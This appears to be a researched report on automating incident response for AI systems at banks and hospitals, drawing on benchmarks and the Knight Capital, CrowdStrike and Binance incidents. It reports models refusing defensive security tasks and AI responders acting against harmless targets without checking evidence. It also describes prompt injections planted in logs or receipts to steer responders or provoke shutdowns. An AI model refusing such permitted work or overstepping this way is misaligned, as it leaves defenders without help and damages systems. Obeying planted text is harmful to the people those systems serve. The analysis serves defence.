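A detector's score may differ from p, the probability that the alert is real. If 40% of the alerts with a score of 0.9 turn out to be real, p is 0.4 for those alerts. The bank can check whether scores match probabilities by comparing past scores with case outcomes.

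The average cost of choosing wrongly is (F + L) multiplied by the distance between the true p and the threshold. If the bank revokes a credential when p is actually 0.2%, it loses about $100 on average. If it halts the fraud model when p is actually 40%, it loses $1 million on average. Calibration is hardest where mistakes cost the most, because a bank that halts its fraud model once in several years has few past cases to learn from.

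Reviewers make mistakes too, but these affect the comparison less than one might expect. Someone should review the alert even if software has already acted, and an analyst who would wrongly dismiss a real attack when asked for approval would also wrongly restore the agent's access afterward. The error does the same harm either way, unless the software's action influences the analyst, who may assume that the credential was revoked for a good reason. Advice can mislead even a careful person. In simulations, *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives AI predictions to a decision maker who updates beliefs rationally but starts from mistaken assumptions. The predictions can make the decision maker more certain of a wrong estimate, and sometimes lead to harmful treatment.

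Harm to patients is harder to put into the formula. If a death counts as an infinite loss, the rule gives no answer when halting a system and leaving it running could each kill a patient, because F and L are then both infinite. A hospital could face this choice with a model that predicts which patients will get worse, since halting it could mean missing a patient who needs help. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, finds that with an infinite loss, if recovery can fail, the best policy is to reset the system at the first sign of every attack, however disruptive the reset is. This works in the model because a reset never injures anyone.

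But the rule depends only on the ratio of F to L, so the hospital can compare harms without pricing them. If clinicians expect a needless halt to cause 0.02 missed deteriorations and a compromised model to cause 0.06 during a review, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 25%. They would still have to estimate both numbers and decide whether the harms are equally serious.

Finally, the rule assumes that nobody is manipulating the alerts. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it, or exceed it to provoke a shutdown.

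### Decisions that unfold over time

An incident usually involves several alerts and choices, so researchers often model automated response as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The defender in this model can't directly see whether an attacker is present. It estimates the probability of each possibility, updates these estimates as evidence arrives, and chooses actions for their long-term effects. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its defender a reward with two parts, one for security and one for keeping operations running.

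If an alert about the fraud model is 2% likely to be real, its odds are 1 to 49. If the model then approves a kind of payment it normally refuses, and this is ten times as likely under attack as in normal use, the odds rise to 10 to 49, or 17%. If the model also fails a test that a compromised model is 50 times as likely to fail as an uncompromised one, the odds rise to 500 to 49, or 91%. The bank would hold large payments after the unusual approval and halt the model after the failed test. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

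Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, prove that thresholds can still be the best policy when the defender faces the choice repeatedly. Their defender must take three actions in a fixed order: revoke users' certificates, block suspicious network addresses, and close the gateway to all outside traffic. Under certain conditions on the alert data, the best policy has a separate threshold for each action, and the thresholds never fall from one action to the next. Closing the gateway, which stops the service for everyone, therefore needs at least as much evidence as revoking certificates.

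The thresholds were learned in simulation, using statistics from an emulated network with 31 components. The attacker starts at a random moment and follows a fixed script. The alerts triggered by the most skilled attacker mostly resembled those from ordinary traffic, which makes it hard for the probability to reach any threshold in time.

Responses that only sometimes work can cost more than they save, even with perfect detection. Kreidl's model has three states (normal, under attack and failed) and three actions (wait, defend and reset). Suppose an attack begins in 10% of normal periods, would succeed in 20% of the periods after that, and does no harm until it succeeds. If defending stops the attack in 30% of periods and a reset always works, then by Kreidl's formula defending is worthwhile only when a period of it costs less than about a fifth as much as a reset. Otherwise it is cheaper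 to let some attacks succeed and reset the system afterwards. Reviewers rejected an earlier version of the manuscript in 2010 because they thought the model too simple to be of much practical use, so it is better as a warning against automatic action than as a guide to any particular system.

### Checking before acting

Often the best response is a quick check. When p is 50%, waiting for a person to review the fraud model costs $250,000 on average, and halting it costs $1 million. If an automatic test on old payments can show whether there is an attack before the attacker takes more than $25,000, running the test first costs at most $12,500 on average.

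*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) measures how often checking is worthwhile in a simulated chemical plant. When a group of sensor readings freezes, the cause may be a broken network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a frozen module, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes, during which the plant may drift towards an emergency shutdown.

Gathering evidence before acting was the best choice in 15.5% of ambiguous decisions. In a harder set of cases, the figure was 33.1% when the plant had no backup channel. On these harder cases, a fixed playbook that always acted first caused more than three times as much avoidable loss as a learned rule. The learned rule also made mistakes, and it gathered evidence first in 47% of the cases where delay was especially harmful.

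Mohammadi Ruzbahani varied the cost of a shutdown from a quarter to four times its original value, and the share of decisions that favoured checking barely changed. This is reassuring for a bank that can estimate its losses only roughly. The method also tolerated moderate errors in the probabilities, but did badly when its training data treated the more likely cause as certain. However, all the incidents were faults, and an attacker who forges or hides evidence would break the method's assumptions.

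Some researchers account for attackers by using a stochastic game instead of a POMDP. A POMDP describes only the defender's choices, while a stochastic game also describes the attacker's (*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, 2025). Both need a description of how the system responds to each action, which a bank is unlikely to have for an AI agent whose behaviour varies between runs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds this kind of planning to language models, acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold if the description is wrong.

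Research of this kind also defines success as more than stopping the attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) presents a method that selects actions by predicted recovery time and treats preserving evidence as one stage of recovery.

### Playbooks and AI responders

A fixed playbook takes the same steps every time, so the bank can test it in advance and explain afterwards what it did. It works less well in an incident its author didn't foresee. An AI agent can follow unexpected evidence and choose its next step, but it can also miss something or take an action that nobody would have put in a playbook.

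*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as investigators of ten ordinary cloud servers. The researchers broke into each server with a real attack, such as guessing a weak password or planting a malicious software package, and saved a copy of its disk. The model received the copy with security alerts and scan results, and had to write reports on the intrusion and a plan to repair the damage. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions triggered alerts, so the model had to find the rest by searching.

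Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, a model could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause) and up to two for a correct and complete repair plan. Three language models marked the answers. A human expert marked a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing their scores and agreed closely with them.

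| Model | Detection | Repair planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

No model found and repaired everything on any server, and all 23 were better at detection than at planning. A typical plan included killing the malicious process but not replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked. The models also had trouble finding the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart, such as a hidden scheduled task. They averaged 58.8% on these, though a conventional scanner scored only 2.1%.

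Wang and colleagues then gave some of the models written routines based on how an incident-response team works. The routines contained no facts about the ten servers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, perhaps because it stopped searching at the end of the routine. A bank could reduce this risk by having its AI responder complete the routine and then search for anything the routine omits.

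Newer models have done better on a narrower task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public training exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The scores probably overstate the models' skill, because the exercise dates from 2017 and some models could answer many questions without looking at the data. The questions also indicated what to look for, while models in SecRespond had to examine servers without that guidance.

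Refusals are a practical problem in both studies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten SecRespond servers, so its average covers only the other nine. Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals in 5 of Claude Fable 5's 93 runs on the defensive questions. Such refusals are another reason to arrange access to an alternative model in advance.

Neither study gave the models any live controls. Every SecRespond server was also compromised, so the scores don't reflect how often a model would recommend shutting down a healthy server, which is the error that F measures.

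### From compromised servers to compromised AI

SecRespond tested AI as the investigator, and none of the ten servers was a compromised AI system. But AI agents run on ordinary servers, so some, though not all, of the findings apply directly. A thief who steals the dispute agent's key may also leave a hidden scheduled task, and a responder that fails to replace a server's leaked passwords may well fail to replace the agent's key.

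| Task | Ordinary server | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find what keeps the attack alive | Hidden services, scheduled tasks, added login keys | These, and also false memories, altered prompts and poisoned documents |
| Cut off the attacker | Replace passwords, block addresses | These, and also remove tools and stop automatic forwarding between agents |
| Undo the damage | Restore files and settings | Also reverse payments and correct letters that customers have received |
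| Confirm the repair | Check that malicious files are gone and the service works | Also repeat the attack many times, because it may succeed only occasionally |

For a compromised agent, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody yet knows where the malicious instruction is, so they are good candidates for automation when they would cause little disruption.

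A model that scores high on SecRespond can probably search a disk, but the score is weak evidence that it can safely investigate a prompt injection, because the merchant's PDF can also mislead the AI that investigates it.

### Building the response into the agent

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into an agent's own working loop. Each of its rules names a tool that triggers it, describes an incident in plain English and lists the steps for repairing the damage. A rule for the dispute agent could apply whenever the agent saves a note to memory. The agent would check whether the note exempts a merchant from scrutiny and, if so, delete it and hold any related refund.

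After using the named tool, the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred. If so, it carries out the repair, abandons the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues tested this on three GPT-5 agents. One wrote and ran code, one acted in a simulated home, and one used a web browser.

| Result | Code | Simulated home | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected | 542 of 567 | 143 of 143 | 44 of 47 |
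| Repairs that succeeded with written steps | Not compared | 92% | 98% |
| Repairs that succeeded when the agent improvised | Not compared | 81% | 77% |
| Average time to detect and repair | 17 seconds | 31 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Incidents in three successive rounds | 54, 6, 0 | 67, 5, 2 | 8, 1, 0 |

The difference between written and improvised repairs is a good reason to keep playbooks even when an AI agent carries them out. Incidents fell over the three rounds, but each round repeated the same tasks, so the fall shows that the new rules prevented known incidents from recurring and is only weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Xiao and colleagues also knew the test's risk categories when they wrote the repair rules, an advantage a bank would not have against a new attack. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the agents detected between 85% and 96% of incidents, but some of the repairs were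 impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be about 3.5%, or 35,000 false alarms a day at a bank with a million daily sessions. The checks also made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer.

A more serious limit is that AIR checks each action only after it happens. Repair was impossible or did not apply in 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. If the dispute agent has sent a customer's payments to a merchant, deleting its copy of the letter will not undo that. Such actions need a check beforehand. The agent also judges its own conduct, so a hidden instruction that controls it might influence the check. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the agent has low confidence, but a hijacked agent may have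 high confidence even when it is wrong.

### Giving an AI responder live controls

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether AI responders act when they should. Four models investigated a simulated attack that began with a phishing email. They could isolate computers, block web domains and reset users' accounts. Each model handled 40 cases of up to 15 steps each, while the attacker kept advancing.

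| Model | Cases in which it took a containment action | Cases with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Under the decision rule, they behaved as if F were close to zero. That might be tolerable for resetting one user's password, but hardly for isolating a payment server.

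Planted instructions also changed the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases when they were written to fit the incident, though obvious ones rarely worked. Barnes used simulated logs and a fairly constrained attacker. It had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how analysts would have done. Newer versions of these models have come out since the test in January 2026. They score better on investigation, but those scores do not show whether they have fixed the older models' main problem, a lack of restraint.

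One solution is to let the AI investigate freely but restrict what it can do. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) requires the agent to submit a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software rejects the report if a field is missing or the requested action isn't on an approved list. In 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack, the software accepted 13 requests to block network traffic, and each block contained the attack. The software rejected four badly formed reports, and in the remaining trial the agent decided not to act.

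The four rejections allowed the attack to continue, so a bank would need a playbook or a person to take over whenever the software rejects a report. An approved list also cannot ensure that the agent picks the right target. Barbieri and colleagues propose checking that the target appears in the logs the agent has read, but their software did this only after the trials. An attacker who can write to those logs could still make the wrong target pass the check.

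The bank could use the decision rule to draw up the approved list. The list would include revoking one session's credential, but halting the fraud model would need a person's approval. For an action between the two, the bank would first need to know p, how often the agent's requests are justified. Barbieri and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so p can't be estimated from their 13 successes. The bank could estimate p by having the agent submit requests for a few months without carrying them out, while analysts record which ones they would have approved.

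## How automated response can cause harm

A list of approved actions limits what response software can do, but an approved action can still cause damage. The software may act on a false alarm, be manipulated by an attacker, or restore a system to a state as faulty as the one it replaced. The mechanisms behind the two best-documented large failures, at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, could also affect AI systems, although neither failure was an attack on AI.

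### False alarms that stop an essential service

Security software needs broad rights over a computer to protect it, and those rights also let the software disable the computer. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify a core Windows file as a virus. The software quarantined the file, as it was designed to do with viruses, and computers in many organisations, including hospitals, began restarting repeatedly.

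A hospital could have the same problem with its AI scribe. If the vendor changes the address the scribe connects to, 300 clinic computers might start contacting the new address on the same morning. Response software might mistake this for a spreading infection and disconnect all 300. Doctors would lose access to the scribe, laboratory results and medication charts. They also couldn't type their own notes, because they would need the same computers.

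CrowdStrike caused the largest failure of this kind. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection data for Windows. The data required 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check for such updates had a bug and passed this one.

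The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart because they loaded the bad file before they could download its replacement. Technicians had to delete the bad file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for each computer's encrypted disk.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego scanned hospitals' internet-facing services and reported in *JAMA Network Open* that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals had detectable disruptions. They counted 1,098 failed services and classed 239 as directly patient-facing. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. Scans from outside also miss internal systems and can't measure harm to patients. The best-known figure for banks is a financial estimate from Parametrix, an insurance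 company, which put direct losses at $1.15 billion for banks in the Fortune 500 and $1.94 billion for health care companies.

A faulty data file caused the CrowdStrike outage, not an attack or a faulty AI model. The outage still shows that protective software with high privileges on millions of computers can accidentally do more damage than most attackers could.

One safeguard is partial isolation. The hospital's software could block a suspect clinic computer from the internet but leave it connected to patient records. This would not stop an infection that spreads through the records system, so the hospital would still need a stronger measure that a person can order.

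### Shutdowns that an attacker provokes

Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords. If a hospital's limit is five, anyone who knows the usernames of its 3,000 staff can lock them all out with 15,000 wrong guesses, without breaking into anything. A script could make that many guesses in minutes.

AI systems give attackers similar opportunities. Suppose a bank's response software suspends its dispute agent after ten prompt injection alerts in an hour. A dishonest merchant could stop the agent by submitting ten receipts that contain injections, even if none of the injections worked. Crude injections would be best, because the detector is sure to notice them. The agent's disputes would then go to clerks who can't keep up, and the merchant might hope that the clerks stop reading receipts carefully. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this, because it would flag the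 merchant's receipts even more reliably.

Directing the response at whoever caused the alert is safer. Ten suspicious receipts from one merchant are a reason to hold only that merchant's disputes. An attacker could use several merchant accounts, but would need to open each one and make a sale through it.

Suspending the whole agent should require evidence that is harder for an outsider to produce, such as a tool call the agent had no reason to make. This evidence arrives later than a suspicious receipt, so the bank accepts some extra risk. A rate limit on refunds can limit the loss in the meantime.

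### Response tools that work for the attacker

Attackers may want to take over an automated response tool because it can already reach the systems they are after. It may be able to disconnect computers, revoke credentials and change firewalls, and other security software may ignore these actions because the tool is expected to take them. An attacker who controlled it could first lock out the security team.

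If the tool uses a language model to read logs, an attacker may be able to trigger a harmful response without stealing anything. Many systems record the username from a failed login, even an invented one, so the attacker could enter a sentence claiming that the security team has approved isolating the payment server. In Barnes's simulated incidents, planted text sometimes changed the models' actions.

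The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved a hijacked AI tool, though the published accounts do not identify it as a response tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job interview with a fictitious company and included malware in the coding test.

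On 20 October, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers found an access token on those systems that let them deploy software on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they deployed a malicious script that reached the service that signs transactions.

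These reports do not show whether the attackers tricked the AI tool with planted instructions or used it through the engineer's account. Better handling of untrusted text would help against planted instructions, but an attacker with a valid login can give the tool ordinary commands. In either case, the tool could do less harm if it could reach only what that engineer needed.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed:

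- Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* *Vibe Coding*, blames employees' use of AI to write software. The engineer infected in June was trying to install an AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement.
- Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* *heist*, gives the internal AI tool and the compromised computer joint billing.
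- Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's own AI was the only novelty. By Segal's account, none of the other steps needed a model.
- Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive them. The FBI blames North Korea for the theft, which North Korea denies.

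Segal's view fits the known facts best, although Cybore has an interest in the subject because it sells a product for detecting suspicious video calls. The June malware came from a tampered installer, not from AI-written code, and a developer could have made the same mistake installing any other program. The experts' belief about North Korean methods is plausible but does not show what happened in this case. The internal tool helped the attackers reach two more engineers, but it is unknown whether they could have done so without it. Segal also lists an overly broad deployment permission as a cause, which may have mattered just as much.

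Binance has since rebuilt the tool, according to Radar Digital, and has hired outside experts to review its findings, which are still preliminary.

### Rolling back into another fault

Removing an update, the obvious repair when trouble follows it, can make the damage worse. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, removed an update and increased its losses. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains why. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

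Knight was preparing its order router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the old function.

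Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop after reaching its target. In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the installation.

When the programme began, the eighth server received flagged orders and ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

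While the router was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they started malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

The old code had done no harm in July because no orders carried the flag. When Knight restored the earlier software, orders did carry it. Removing the new code probably also made the fault harder to find, because the difference between one bad server and seven good ones would have been a strong clue.

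Knight's experience is evidence about rollback and missing limits. The router was not AI, no attacker was involved, and people made the damaging change by hand, so the case doesn't show what happens when response software acts alone. But a program that always removed the latest update after a fault would have made the same change faster.

A bank could make the same mistake with its dispute agent. Suppose last month's version gave refund amounts in cents, but the payment system now expects dollars. If the bank rolled back to that version, the agent would order a $240 refund as 24,000, and the customer would receive $24,000. The bank can reduce the risk by storing the model, prompts, tool settings and data formats together as one version, and by testing the rollback on a copy of the service with today's disputes. It can then roll back a small share of the live service before the rest. If Knight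 had removed the new code from one server and watched that server's orders, its staff might have seen the problem before removing the code from the other six.

### Switching back and forth

Automatic recovery can restart a problem that suspending an AI agent had contained. Suppose a bank suspends the agent that handles its disputes when at least three of the last 50 decisions were wrong, and restores it when that number falls to two. Clerks take over and make few mistakes. As their decisions replace the agent's in the last 50, the number of errors falls and the software restores the agent, although nobody has repaired it. The agent then makes more mistakes and is suspended again.

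Each switch between versions can leave disputes half finished, and a customer may receive contradictory letters. Switching a hospital's deterioration model back and forth in the same way could change a patient's risk score from high to low and back while the patient's condition stays the same, and nurses would soon have good reason to ignore the score.

The bank's mistake was to measure the whole service instead of the agent. While clerks handle the real disputes, the agent can process copies of them without being able to pay anyone. The software could restore the agent only after, say, 300 test decisions with at most three errors. Engineers use the term hysteresis for such a gap between the thresholds for stopping and restarting. A thermostat uses one to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

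A limit on retries is also necessary. If the software restores the agent and has to suspend it again the same day, a person should decide what happens next. Restarting a computer usually clears a fault, but the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage reloaded the cause of the crash each time they restarted.

### Losing evidence

Cloud systems often respond to a faulty program by deleting its container and starting a new one. This restores service within seconds but also deletes temporary files and anything held only in the program's memory. If an AI agent kept the text of a malicious receipt there, investigators may never see it. An attacker could also trigger the replacement to remove traces of the attack.

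The response software can cut the container's network connections, copy its contents and only then delete it. This takes longer and needs storage for confidential data, so a bank might do it only for security alerts, not for every crash. The software should record its own actions in a log that it can add to but not edit or delete. Otherwise, someone who hijacks the software could erase the record of what it did.

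Quick containment can also end an investigation too early. In June, Binance removed the infected computer and the exposed credentials, as a good playbook would require, but the attackers still had what they had already learned. Binance might have protected the engineer's colleagues better by asking which of them the attackers could now identify, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

### Staff who stop checking

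If an AI responder makes 200 requests a day and 198 are justified, a reviewer who approves them all without looking will be right 99% of the time. The bank cannot distinguish this reviewer from a careful one by counting correct decisions, because they differ only on the few unjustified requests, which are the ones that could do serious damage.

Knight's staff ignored warnings in much the same way, although they were not supervising a response tool. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show the limits, so they had to know them by heart.

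The bank can measure reviewers' attention by adding test requests that they should reject and that are disconnected from the live controls. If a reviewer catches six out of twenty, the estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few tests the true rate could well be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The tests need to look realistic, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

It may also help to show the original evidence before the AI's recommendation and to limit the number of requests each person handles. If nobody can review 200 requests properly, the bank should automate the harmless ones openly, because a signature from someone who has not read the request only makes the process look safer than it is.

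### When many firms react alike

A precaution that is sensible for one bank can cause disruption when a hundred banks take it at once. *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* (Smith, 2026) describes a small example from the week after the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned of a possible security problem at SignalPlus, which customers had connected to their exchange accounts. Binance and another exchange, Deribit, removed the access keys linked to SignalPlus. The cause, scope and impact of the problem were unconfirmed.

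Each exchange had good reason to act, since customers can replace keys more easily than they can recover stolen money. But a trader with offsetting positions on the two exchanges could have lost automated control of both positions at once.

An automated response that is harmless when one bank uses it could cause outages when many banks use it at once. AI could make this more common because many banks rent models from the same few providers. Suppose ten banks use one provider for their dispute agents and share a backup provider that can handle the work of only three. One bank can switch to the backup after a warning without its customers noticing, but if all ten switch, the backup becomes overloaded and most of the banks have no working agent, even if the warning was false.

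If many banks rush to the same backup, that can change whether a bank should switch at once or wait for a review. Suppose a warning is 30% likely to be real, and the bank would lose $100,000 during the review if it is. If a needless switch costs $20,000, the bank should switch at once when the warning is more than 17% likely to be real, so here it should switch. If the rush raises that cost to $200,000, the threshold rises to 67% and the bank should wait. A bank that doesn't know what the others are doing may therefore apply its rule correctly using the lower cost, and switch when it should wait.

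Shared security products can also spread one mistake to many organisations at once. If hundreds of banks automatically block every address on the same threat list, one wrong entry could cut them all off from a payment network within minutes, even if none of the banks made an error.

A single bank can't fully solve this problem. It can reserve capacity with its backup provider and test the fallback as if other customers were switching to it at the same time. Its simple rules for small claims should run on its own computers. Using several providers helps only if they don't depend on the same cloud company or security software.

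Concentration also has an advantage, because a shared supplier can fix a fault for all its customers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without customers having to act. Thousands of hospitals and banks running separate systems would probably have taken much longer to fix such a flaw, and some would never have fixed it.

### The danger of waiting

These cases also contain strong evidence against waiting for a person to approve every response, although the failures in them could suggest doing so. The Binance attackers took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, so an analyst who opened the alert after five minutes would have been too late to save any of it.

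Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its router kept trading. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedures to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

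Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A hard stop at $2 million might have caused too many false alarms because the account held several kinds of positions. But even a $200 million limit would have triggered within about a minute and a half.

CrowdStrike sent detection data to all its customers at once because attackers can use a new technique widely within hours. A company that tests every update for a week will avoid some outages but leave its customers unprotected against new techniques for that week.

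A fast response can still fail if it blocks the wrong route. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, lists suspending withdrawals among the exchange's immediate precautions. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the thieves were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, even as the exchange tried to freeze withdrawals.

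Radar Digital explains that the attackers used an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. This let them move assets without going through Binance's normal withdrawal system, and Binance had to develop a special procedure to revoke the delegations. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56 UTC, and Binance finished revoking the delegation on one of the wallets 14 minutes later. An automatic freeze on withdrawals would have been faster than a manual one, but neither would have closed this route.

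Automation is therefore easiest to justify for stopping an irreversible action, such as a large outgoing payment. It is harder to justify for repairs, which depend on knowing the cause. At Knight, an automatic halt would probably have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, while the hasty repair added to the losses. Hospitals can't always rely on this distinction, because stopping a system that monitors patients may also cause irreversible harm.

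### Safeguards on response tools

The table estimates how five common safeguards would have changed the three large incidents.

| Safeguard | Knight Capital, 2012 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how much one action may affect | Large benefit, if the position limit had stopped orders | Large benefit, if each release had gone to a limited number of computers | Large benefit, if the limit had covered delegated transfers |
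| Automatic expiry | Little; a timer would probably have restored the new code too late | Little; crashed computers could not remove the file | Some, if the stolen token had expired before 29 October |
| Approval by two people | A second technician could have noticed the missed server | Uncertain; reviewers might have trusted the faulty check | Some, if the second person had used a separate, clean device |
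| Separate credentials | None | None | Some, by limiting what one compromised computer could reach |
| Staged rollout | Little; Knight did install the code in stages | Large benefit | None |

A limit on scope is the most useful of these because it works even when nobody understands the problem. A hospital might let its software isolate 25 of its 5,000 computers in an hour and require approval for more. The limit has to apply to all playbooks together, or ten playbooks could isolate 250 computers. But if ransomware, which encrypts files for extortion, infects 400 computers in that hour, the software will isolate only 25 and then wait for approval. The hospital could let the duty manager raise the limit with one phone call in such cases.

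Setting the limit in the right place is harder. At Binance, a cap on withdrawals would have missed the delegated transfers. A cap in the signing service would have worked only if the service treated each delegation as permission to move everything in the account.

Automatic expiry lifts a restriction after a set time unless someone renews it. This suits a block on one customer's payments, since a false alarm might otherwise block them all weekend. It is dangerous for a compromised dispute agent, since an attacker could wait for the restriction to lift. The agent's restrictions could instead expire in steps, so that after an hour it may look up payments again but not make refunds. A leaked credential should never become valid again.

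Two-person approval is most valuable when the approvers work independently. If each wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, together they accept 1%, but if the second always follows the first, they still accept 10%. Requiring two people also slows approval. If each is available within ten minutes 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. One solution is to let one person stop a system but require two to restore it or change its permissions, except where stopping it could endanger patients.

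Giving each tool its own credentials limits what an attacker can do with those stolen from one tool. The model that reads the logs should not be able to act, and the program that acts should accept only fixed commands. The response tool should not be able to access or change the security team's emergency accounts. These measures achieve little if an administrator keeps every credential on the same laptop.

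Staged rollout sends a change to a few systems first and waits to see whether problems appear. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of data. Staging can reveal a fault only if the first systems receive the kind of work that triggers it. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the orders that activated the fault arrived only on 1 August, after the last stage.

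A bank can apply the same idea to a new playbook by first having the software only record its requests, then letting it act on a few disputes, and then on all of them. Recording requests doesn't test whether the actions work, so the bank also has to try them on a copy of the system.

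## What financial supervisors expect

A bank examiner may ask who can stop the dispute agent and when someone last tested its off switch. Whether the bank must have a good answer depends on the country and on the type of document the question is based on. A law is binding, guidance describes what a supervisor considers sound practice, and a proposal may still change. Supervisors differ in how firmly they hold banks to guidance.

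Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Banks under the OCC hold 67% of all US bank assets, according to an OCC cybersecurity report (2026). The two main documents the agencies have issued on banks' models and AI since April 2026 are both guidance, one issued jointly and the other by the OCC alone.

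### The April guidance on models

From 2011, US banks based their model risk management on guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-13, announces the new guidance to the banks the OCC supervises.

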